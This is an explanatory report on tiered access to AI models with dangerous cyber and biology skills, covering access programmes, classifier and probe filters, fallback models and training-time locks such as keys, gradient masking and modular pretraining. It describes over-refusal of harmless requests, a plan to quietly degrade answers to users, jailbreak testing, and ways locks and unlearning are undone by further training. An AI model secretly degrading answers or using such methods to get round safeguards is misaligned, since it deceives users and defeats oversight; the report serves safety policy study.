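Differential access, a 2025 strategy for models with strong cyber skills, centers on the people who defend computer systems. The developer rates each model's cyber ability on a scale from no skill to that of a well-resourced state. It promotes low-risk models widely, manages access to riskier ones, and limits the most dangerous to a few defenders. It chooses those defenders by how securely they can use the model and how many other people their work protects.

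In a sample scheme for the middle level, operating system makers get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security companies and researchers can get an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the standard safeguards. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers follow much the same pattern. The bank's tester doesn't fit this scheme well, because the tester's job is to attack a named target. To serve the tester, the provider would need to approve both the person and the specific assignment.

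The strategy also calls for help for defenders, such as cheaper access, computing time and training. The rationale is that attackers will get similar skills from open or stolen models anyway, so a developer who restricts everyone equally puts defenders at a disadvantage.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort whole systems instead of requests. Their first tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that people can use anonymously and download. The second, for research and development, requires registration and more identity checks as capability rises. The third contains the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations can use, under full logging. A system's tier is

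T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S},

where the four terms are the tiers suggested by its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. A model with second-tier capability that can act for long periods without supervision therefore goes into the third tier. Calling it a teaching aid doesn't bring it down again.

This rule is simple to apply, but it does little to distinguish the maintainer, the tester and the intruder when they ask the same question. It decides which system they may use, but any of them could still ask that question within it. It would probably also put a model like Fable 5.1, which anyone can now buy, into the tier for vetted organisations.

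### Privacy, exclusion and discretion

All these schemes collect information that can do harm. Wybitul warns that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. In security work the records are especially sensitive because the tester's conversations may describe flaws the bank hasn't fixed yet. Storing the records with the customer helps large companies, but Axios notes that OpenAI's system doesn't cover its consumer plans, so an independent researcher on a personal subscription has to accept whatever records the provider keeps.

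Verification is also easiest for people with an established employer in a rich country. Some countries don't issue the certificates that Wybitul's strictest category requires, and the paper suggests that providers approve users there by hand in the meantime. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are frequently attacked but often lack the staff to qualify for advanced tools. Differential access would reach many of them through security companies that protect several clients. It would still leave out volunteers who maintain widely used programs alone and have no institution to vouch for them.

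The June order was blunter because it excluded people by nationality. Nationality is weak evidence of purpose, so the order barred a great many harmless people, and an American intruder could have kept access if Anthropic had been able to enforce it selectively.

Companies now mostly decide who qualifies for access, which was Shevlane's worry about structured access. Toh and Jain object that developers who assign their own tiers can act quickly but face no independent check. They propose that regulators administer access and that an independent body certify each system's tier. They concede that restricting the most capable systems concentrates that capability in fewer hands.

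Giving the decision to a government doesn't guarantee clear rules either. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the Trump administration had approved, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to the press that officials were choosing company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. To serve the tester or the volunteer maintainer, that process would need published criteria, a reason for any refusal and a way to appeal. Toh and Jain's criteria cover how to assign a system to a tier, but not how a user could challenge a regulator's refusal.

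## Filters and access tiers around a shared model

If a provider decides to give exploits to a bank's security tester but not to an anonymous customer, it has to make one shared model serve them differently. Providers do this with instructions, trained refusals, filters, weaker substitute models and limits on tools, all of which leave the model's computation intact. Some of these controls can vary by account, while others are the same for everyone.

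### Instructions and trained refusals

A system prompt is the easiest control to vary from one request to the next. The server can add "this user is a pharmacist, so discuss drug interactions in full" to one request and leave it out of another, and both can still run in the same batch. The extra text takes little computation, but the server can reuse a cached prompt only up to the point where the two prompts differ.

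Nothing in the server makes the model obey a system prompt. The provider also can't rely on system prompts to restrict API customers, because those customers write their own. A system prompt that describes the user as a licensed tester is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. System prompts are therefore more useful for keeping a company's app to its purpose than for keeping a dangerous skill from some of the provider's customers.

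Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on requests it should decline. The refusals are built into the weights, so they are the same for every account, and the model can make exceptions only on the basis of the text. This is why relaxing the filters alone helped OpenAI's approved customers so little with advanced attack work. Anthropic serves the public and vetted testers from the same weights. The testers need a model that doesn't refuse their requests, so Anthropic has to rely on filters to block the same requests from everyone else.

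### How a classifier learns what to block

A classifier is separate from the model's weights, so the server can apply it to one account and not to another. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's method, in which the developer writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden in some field. A language model writes many example conversations of both kinds, and the developer trains a smaller language model to tell them apart. If the rules change, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

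The classifier gives each conversation a score, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. Lowering that threshold blocks more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones.

In the 2025 system, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer as the model wrote it. Together they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's chat application.

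Anthropic has since replaced that design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt, because the same sentence can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. It was harder to defeat than the older pair of classifiers but took 50% more computation, since a fairly large classifier had to read everything.

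They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads every conversation and passes anything suspicious to the better one, so a false alarm at the first stage costs only a second look. The first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger one costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

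and 77% of that goes on the first stage. Most of the money was still paying for a language model to read ordinary conversations.

### Using the model's own internal states

The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe. While the guarded model writes, it computes activations anyway, and the probe reuses them. For each token t, the probe multiplies the activations ψₜ by a learned set of numbers w and turns the result into a probability of harm:

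pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b).

Here b is a learned constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe is hard to train because the labels cover whole conversations, while a live filter has to score each token before the conversation ends. If a harmful conversation opens with ten harmless sentences, ordinary training would push the probe to score those sentences as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger the filter, and weighted the training toward the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This weighting gives the harmless opening little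 influence on training. It also heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation, which would cut the answer off in live use.

In the finished system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The server then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

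| System | Computation compared with the older pair | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' compute, not of the model's. If the older pair still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add a little under 1%. This estimate is rough because both the classifiers and the models had changed since 2025.

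Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the improvement is much smaller against their own version of the older design, which had a rate of only 0.073%. Their two-stage system without a probe also refused less often than the final one. These rates count both correct and wrongful refusals, and most are probably wrongful because harmful requests are rare. Wrongful refusals also affect some users more than others, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

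The system held up well against hired testers, who made 198,000 attempts to break it in about 1,700 hours of work. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got the model to answer all eight test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. All eight questions, however, were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with those, so a strict filter inconveniences few customers. Cybersecurity is much harder to filter, because defenders need much of the same help as attackers.

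The probe is a detector that reads the model's internal states without changing them. When it detects something, the system still responds by blocking the text.

### Handing a blocked request to a weaker model

A provider can send a request that its classifier flags to a different model instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this with Fable 5, sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and telling the user each time. This reduces what the system can do because Opus 4.8, Axios reported, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic already runs Opus 4.8 for other customers, so it doesn't need an extra model, but Opus can't reuse Fable's cache and has to process the conversation again.

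A fallback also lets the provider set a stricter threshold, because a harmless user who triggers the filter gets a worse answer instead of none. In early data from Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers have a much broader scope.

The filters covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, models of the Mythos class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's shell, and did better than specialised protein models. That skill is useful for gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.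 Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" was sent there at first, though it soon got a normal answer.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended the strict filters. He argued that Anthropic was never going to offer the public an unfiltered Mythos, so the practical alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all of the time. This is a good argument for most users but a weak one for biologists, whose questions mostly went to Opus anyway.

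Anthropic had planned to treat requests aimed at building frontier language models differently, by lowering the quality of Fable's answers without telling the user. Critics objected that researchers could no longer trust their measurements of the model, and, according to Understanding AI, Anthropic switched to a visible handover the day after the launch. Secrecy is somewhat useful against attackers, because they don't learn that the filter has caught them. But honest users who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or the provider is holding it back, so they don't know to apply for access.

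Filters can also lower a model's performance on general work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, where Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards. Because the two models have the same weights, the gap is an unusually clean measure of how much the filters reduce performance.

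According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing with the newest version, Fable 5.2, than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the block counts alone can't confirm this, because a classifier can block less either by becoming more precise or by letting more harmful requests through.

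### Permissions on tools

A language model only writes text. To read a file or scan a network, it needs a tool, which is a program that other software runs. The model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and inputs, and that software controls whether the tool runs.

Least privilege works well for tools because they are separate and named, like the files Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. A bank can give its customer-service assistant a tool that looks up the caller's own account but no tool that transfers money. The assistant then cannot make a transfer, however the caller words the request. The software can also offer different tools to different staff, or require a person to approve certain actions.

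These permissions protect the systems that the tools connect to. They do less to restrict a skill, because a user can ask the model for an exploit as text and run it on another machine.

A provider can also offer a capability through a product with a fixed purpose. Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether the customer fixes them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on its Enterprise plan could run these scans with Mythos 5. Help Net Security reports that they can now use Mythos 5.2 for them without joining Anthropic's vetting programme. These customers get much of the model's skill at finding flaws without general access to Mythos. This only partly separates defensive from offensive use, since a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too.

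### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic has used most of these controls together since June. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable and Mythos still share one model, and both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Organisations apply for Mythos through either a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme.

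Anthropic can lift the safeguards separately for each field. At the June launch, it gave its cybersecurity partners a version without the cyber safeguards. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

In Anthropic's tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the filters. An outside bug bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Anthropic thinks preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice them.

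### The Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic ran two schemes for cyber defenders. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos, while the original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted teams reduced safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic combined them on 6 October into one programme with three tiers. All three tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but apply different safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards for people outside the programme "block most cyber work".

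The table follows the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the programme's help page.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Also authorised break-in tests, exploits and other offensive tools | Also authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
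| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that filters still block Red Team users from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

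Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work. Individuals also need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.

To get Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws). A smaller firm can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. A company's in-house team must name its leader, prove the company has a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government,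 and the applicant must explain what it can't do under Red Team Access.

When a team applies for Red Team Access, Anthropic asks it for a general assurance that the company authorises its tests. That is close to the fact missing in the case of the bank's tester, whose contract the model can't see. But the published rules don't require anyone to submit the contract for each job, so a tester with this access could use it against a system the contract doesn't cover.

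Anthropic can also refuse an organisation for reasons that have little to do with the organisation's skill. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic lists the risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access, and promises to be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

### Workspaces, keys and other people's customers

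Approval doesn't usually give everyone in a company the same access. An API customer's administrator must assign the tier to a workspace, a separate area of the account with its own members, other than the default one. Anthropic applies the programme only to API traffic from assigned workspaces that meet the security requirements. A bank could therefore put its testers in a Red Team workspace, its other security staff in a Defense one and everybody else in neither. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns the tier to a role instead. On the smaller Team plan, every user gets Defense Access.

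Administrators count towards the seat limit in the two higher tiers. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit, so administrators have a strong reason to remove people who have left the team.

Anthropic restricts API keys because they can be stolen. For Defense Access, keys must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic doesn't allow them. Workspaces in the two higher tiers already have to turn them off. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives a short-lived credential. From the same date, Defense users must also use a login method that a fake website can't capture. By default, Anthropic also requires everyone in the programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

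Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that tests its clients' systems has to apply again for each service it offers. Its clients may receive finished reports but can't prompt the model or see its raw output. In October, Anthropic wasn't accepting applications for products that customers use themselves. By December it had opened applications for "constrained" defensive products, such as a scanner whose users can't direct the model. It still bars products whose customers can write their own prompts, because thousands of people Anthropic has never checked could otherwise get the same permissions through one approved account.

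### What the test of the tiers found

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which asks a model to plan and carry out cyber operations with several stages. The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges, or 50 trials per tier. Help Net Security gives the results:

- Without access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt.
- Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded.
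- Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34.

Without any safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The Red Team rate was 68%. Fifty trials give only a rough success rate, with a standard 95% interval of about 54% to 79%, and repeated attempts at one challenge make it less certain. But the match is easy to believe because nothing was blocked.

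In the test, the same weights were almost useless for these operations from one account and fully useful from another. Opus 5.5 did as well under Red Team Access as it did with no safeguards, so on these tasks its trained refusals added little or no protection beyond the filters. If they had been stopping many of the tasks, the model would have kept refusing them once the filters were out of the way, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with OpenAI's advanced requests.

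The Defense result is harder to interpret. All four trials that escaped the filters succeeded, but we can't tell from the published counts whether they were acceptable defensive work or attacks that the filters missed. We also can't tell how far the other 46 got. If the safeguards stopped a trial only at the last stage, the user might already have the most useful part of the attack.

The bigger omission is how often the filters block legitimate work. Even a filter that blocked every request containing the word "server" might block every trial from an account without access, which would look like a perfect result. To judge the Defense tier, we would also need to know how often it interrupts malware analysis and incident response, which it is supposed to allow. Anthropic warns members that they may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work, but doesn't say how often. The reported results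 also cover only Opus 5.5, not Mythos, and don't include stolen accounts or attempts to evade the filters.

Even so, Anthropic can restrict individual requests in the sense that matters to customers. It can treat two requests to the same weights very differently, and it can change a customer's tier without retraining the model. But this falls well short of giving each task only the access it needs. Permission belongs to a workspace or role and covers a field as broad as authorised break-in testing, for every job, at all times. Only the classifier assesses each request separately, and it did not intervene in any of 50 trials under Red Team Access. For those users, nearly all the protection comes from choosing the right people and keeping everyone else out of their accounts.

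## Locking or separating capabilities during training

A filter restricts access to a capability only if requests must pass through it. Developers can also build a restriction into the weights. Some methods train a model to answer certain questions only when its input contains a key or specifies an approved role. Others confine a capability to particular weights, which the provider can switch off or delete.

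### Training a model to require a key

In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to reveal some knowledge only to users who have a key. The key is a string of ten random tokens at the start of the system prompt. Each training example contains a question, a preferred response and a rejected one. For questions on a restricted subject, a full answer is preferred to a refusal if the key is present, and the refusal is preferred if the key is absent.

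For a question x and key k, training minimises

L = −log σ(β log [f(y₊ | k, x) / f₀(y₊ | k, x)] − β log [f(y₋ | k, x) / f₀(y₋ | k, x)]).

Here y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one, f is the probability the model gives to a response, f₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as y₊ becomes more probable relative to y₋. Because the key is part of the input, the same weights can learn to answer in one case and refuse in the other.

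One test restricted medical questions from an online forum. The reported precision and recall imply that the models answered fewer than 1% of the restricted questions without the key. Another test used biographies of invented authors, which the models had first memorised. The models scored 97% to 99% on F1, which combines precision and recall, but a model that never refused would have scored 95%, because only one test question in eleven called for a refusal. The precision and recall for this test imply that the three models answered about 1%, 11% and 17% of the restricted questions without the key.

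Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and report that the models refused every time. But someone who has the weights doesn't need to guess the key, since Taylor and colleagues unlocked similar models by training them on a single correct answer. The lock only withholds medical knowledge that the Llama models already had and still contain.

Even so, a key could be useful on a hosted service. The server could add it to the request after checking the account, so the customer would never see it. The public would face both the filters and a model that refuses, while approved users would get a model that helps. How much protection this adds to the filters depends on whether the refusals withstand jailbreaks, which can't be tested by guessing keys.

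### Roles instead of keys

A company may need more than two levels of access. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented companies with 20 roles each and put the user's role before each question. In one scheme for labeling roles, the chief executive is "1" and a direct subordinate is "1.2". They trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 6,000 examples, which included questions from roles that were entitled to an answer and from roles that weren't.

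The models learned the rules only roughly. On questions adapted from an existing dataset, models that wrote the answers themselves granted 24% to 34% of forbidden requests and refused 17% to 23% of permitted ones. The best separate classifier still granted about 18% of forbidden requests. The test was hard because a clustering program assigned questions to roles, so similar questions could have different rules. Real policies may be clearer, but a company could hardly accept error rates near these.

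*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tests models in a setting where the right decision is always clear. When a user asks a question about a database, the model should write a query in SQL, the standard database language, unless the answer needs a table or column that the user's role isn't allowed to access. Given only the access policy and no examples, GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of forbidden requests on one set of databases and 76% on another.

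A second model call to check the finished query against the policy raised these figures to 86% and 95%, but with this check, more than a fifth of the refusals on the second set were wrong. Klisura and colleagues also trained models on such decisions and report a better balance between safety and usefulness, but long and complex policies made every approach less reliable.

An ordinary database could have enforced these rules perfectly, and Klisura and colleagues used a conventional program to produce the correct answers for their test. A company that can write its policy in terms of tables and columns has little reason to rely on a language model to enforce it. Training a model to answer according to the user's role is more attractive for subjects such as virology, where nobody can list the forbidden items, but reliable training examples are also harder to produce for those subjects. In either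 case, the model's weights contain the answers for every role.

### Scrambling the last step

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, puts the lock just before the model's output. At each step a language model produces a final vector h, and an output matrix turns h into a score for every possible token. K-OTG scrambles the vector by reordering its numbers, flipping some signs and applying three reflections. Together these operations amount to multiplying by a matrix T that has an exact inverse, so a server that receives the right key can restore the vector:

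hTT⁻¹ = h.

Without the key, the output matrix receives the scrambled vector and produces useless scores. The server derives a new T for each request from its own secret, so a user can't work out T from earlier answers. Khan also trains the model, through a LoRA adapter, to write a fixed "blocked" message when the key is missing.

Khan tested this lock on models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, using separate keys for general questions, code and mathematics. The right key unlocked 91% to 96% of prompts, and a wrong key unlocked at most 10%. The scrambling step, which he wrote in Python, cut speed by about 40%, though better code should reduce the slowdown. The quality tests used about 20 examples each, too few to show whether the lock harms the answers.

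K-OTG doesn't remove any skill, because the scrambling happens after every layer has run and h contains the result. In live use, if a user has no key, the server returns the "blocked" message without running the model. For an API customer, this amounts to an account check. Khan acknowledges that the lock works only if nobody can remove the scrambling step from the server, so it gives little protection against someone who has copied the weights and can run them with other software.

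### Permissions tied to adapters

A provider can also put restricted knowledge in an adapter and attach the adapter only for approved users. Almheiri and colleagues describe two such systems. PermissionedLLMs groups records that require the same credentials into a domain and adapts the model to each domain. AdapterSwap trains separate LoRA adapters for different access levels and selects among them when a request arrives.

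Suppose a bank trains one adapter on its legal files and another on its personnel files, and the shared model was trained on neither. A request processed without the personnel adapter can't draw on the personnel files, however it is worded, because none of the weights it uses were trained on them.

This works because the files are private and are introduced only after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. But a general model learns about viruses and software flaws during pretraining, and adding an adapter can't remove that knowledge from the shared weights. To keep it in an adapter, the developer would first have to keep it out of pretraining.

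### Removing knowledge for everyone

Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of the training text. If a model has never read detailed virology papers, a little extra training can't easily bring out that knowledge, because the model has little of it. But the documents to remove are hard to find among trillions of words. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that found 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

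Filtering also affects every user alike. To offer one version with virology and one without, the developer has to train two models from scratch.

Unlearning starts from a finished model instead. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains the model so that hazardous text produces internal states close to a fixed random direction, while ordinary text produces nearly the same states as before. RMU takes far less compute than training the model again, but further training can largely undo its effect. When Jin and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83% to 44%, where guessing gives 25%. They then trained it further on ordinary instructions, leaving out life-science material,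 and the score rose to 78%.

Unlearning also affects all users, unless the provider keeps both versions of the model and pays to serve them. The methods below aim to match the durability of filtering with a single training run, while keeping the knowledge available to some users.

### Controlling which weights learn from which text

During training, the model predicts a piece of text, and a procedure called backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight. The gradient shows how changing that weight would affect the prediction error, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Normally every text can change every weight, so knowledge of a subject spreads through the network.

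*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies gradients by masks that depend on the text. A mask value of 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it. The model can still use all its weights to make a prediction, but the masks limit training updates to a chosen region of those weights. The developer can later delete that region.

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests why imperfect labels may be good enough. While training a 303-million-parameter model, they sent the gradients for the word "California", and no other word, to a single position in the model's internal vectors across layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, that position was also closely associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas". They call this effect absorption. Once a region of the model specialises in some labelled examples, the model tends to learn related unlabelled material there too.

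Researchers used the same idea to remove a topic from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons and made stories about forests and trees update mainly those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the topic better than leaving the labelled ones out of the training data. They also applied the method to a 700-million-parameter model.

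### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, a stricter version of a method by Cloud and colleagues. The earlier method masked gradients as they flowed back through the network, which disturbed learning elsewhere and still let some restricted text change the general weights. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients normally, then sets some of them to zero just before the update. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in each layer for the restricted subject, and sorts the training text into three groups.

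| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as ordinary | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The ordinary examples have already taught the model to work without them.

A restricted document that the labeller missed goes into the unlabelled group, where it can change any weight. With filtering, a missed document would train the whole model, but here the reserved weights already help to predict that kind of text, so they receive most of the update. Shilov and colleagues measured gradients with the masks off and found that restricted text did mainly change the reserved weights.

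Researchers measured the leak in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the restricted skill. In one run, the labeller missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was about 0.7% of the missed text. It stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish had no label. Larger models leaked less, though the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

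A harder test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. The model had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They compared this model with models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

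The masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, as intended. In neighbouring subjects it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one, probably because it kept some chemistry and medicine while learning less of the biology in those articles. Masking also slowed learning in general, which Shilov and colleagues estimate was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of training compute. Filtering slightly improved general performance, because the model trained on other text in the time saved.

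They then trained each model on biology to see how quickly the knowledge came back. The model treated with RMU matched an unrestricted model after 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million. The strictly filtered and masked models needed 92 million each, so on this test masking was as durable as never training on the articles. But the experiments measured only how well the models predict text, and a model of this size couldn't give dangerous help in biology anyway.

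### Several versions from one training run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this in July to several subjects at once. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core block and one small module for each restricted subject. If x is the input to the blocks, the output is

h = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x),

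where E₁ is the core, the other E's are modules, and each m is 1 or 0. Four modules give 2⁴, or 16, possible combinations.

When a batch of training text comes from virology, the core and the virology module both help to predict it, and the module always learns from it. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from about half of these batches, because a completely frozen core would be less competent at the subject when the module is on. Anthropic's summary of the research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, instead describes the core as frozen during this step. For ordinary text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it.

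The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Each of the four restricted subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) had about 40 million tokens. Roland and colleagues measured performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

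With accurate labels, switching off a GRAM module had about the same effect as filtering out the subject, and training on about 500,000 tokens of the missing subject didn't restore it any more easily than after filtering. Five filtered models would have cost five times as much to train. When half the training data had no labels, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

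Even a ratio of 0.60 is far from zero, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is grammar, statistics and general science, which it can learn elsewhere. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still reached 0.65 on them. The ratio shows that GRAM behaves much like filtering, but it doesn't measure how much help either model would give someone working with viruses.

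Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training a base model on the ordinary text alone and then training a LoRA adapter for each restricted subject. With full labels this did about as well as GRAM, and software for serving many adapters already exists. GRAM did better when half the labels were missing, where the adapters also scored 0.85, and when several subjects were switched on together. Combining several adapters generally made the model worse, but GRAM modules worked together even though training never switched them all on at once.

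Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both filtering and GRAM, larger models kept less of the removed subject relative to an ordinary model. They ran each method only once at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's result on the retained subject at 5 billion parameters didn't fit the trend. They attribute this to GRAM's training settings. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

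### A key that rearranges the weights

All these methods protect a published model only if the developer leaves the restricted part out of the download. In June 2026, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues proposed in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* a way to publish both the public and restricted capabilities in one file. In their tiered language models, the key is a list of attention heads and neurons to swap with others in different layers. The swaps change what the network computes by rearranging about 5% of the weights, without altering their values.

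Rearranging an existing model this way would wreck it, so the developer has to train both arrangements together:

1. The model learns from public text in its normal arrangement and, on some steps, in the keyed one too.
2. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement. The other weights learn from both, so the public model comes to rely on them.
3. The developer then freezes the other weights and trains the movable ones on the restricted material, with the key applied.

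In the third stage, training minimises

L = L_private + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model now).

The second term measures how far the public model's predictions have moved, and penalises any drift.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. After training on 4 billion tokens of Spanish, the larger model was better at Spanish with the key but had not improved without it. After training on instructions, it won over 85% of comparisons on an instruction-following test with the key and about 15% without it. The smaller model memorised 400 facts about invented people, and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Joint training can add as little as 5% to the computation needed for pretraining. The researchers also report that the models resisted attempts to extract the restricted skills by further training or with part of the key.

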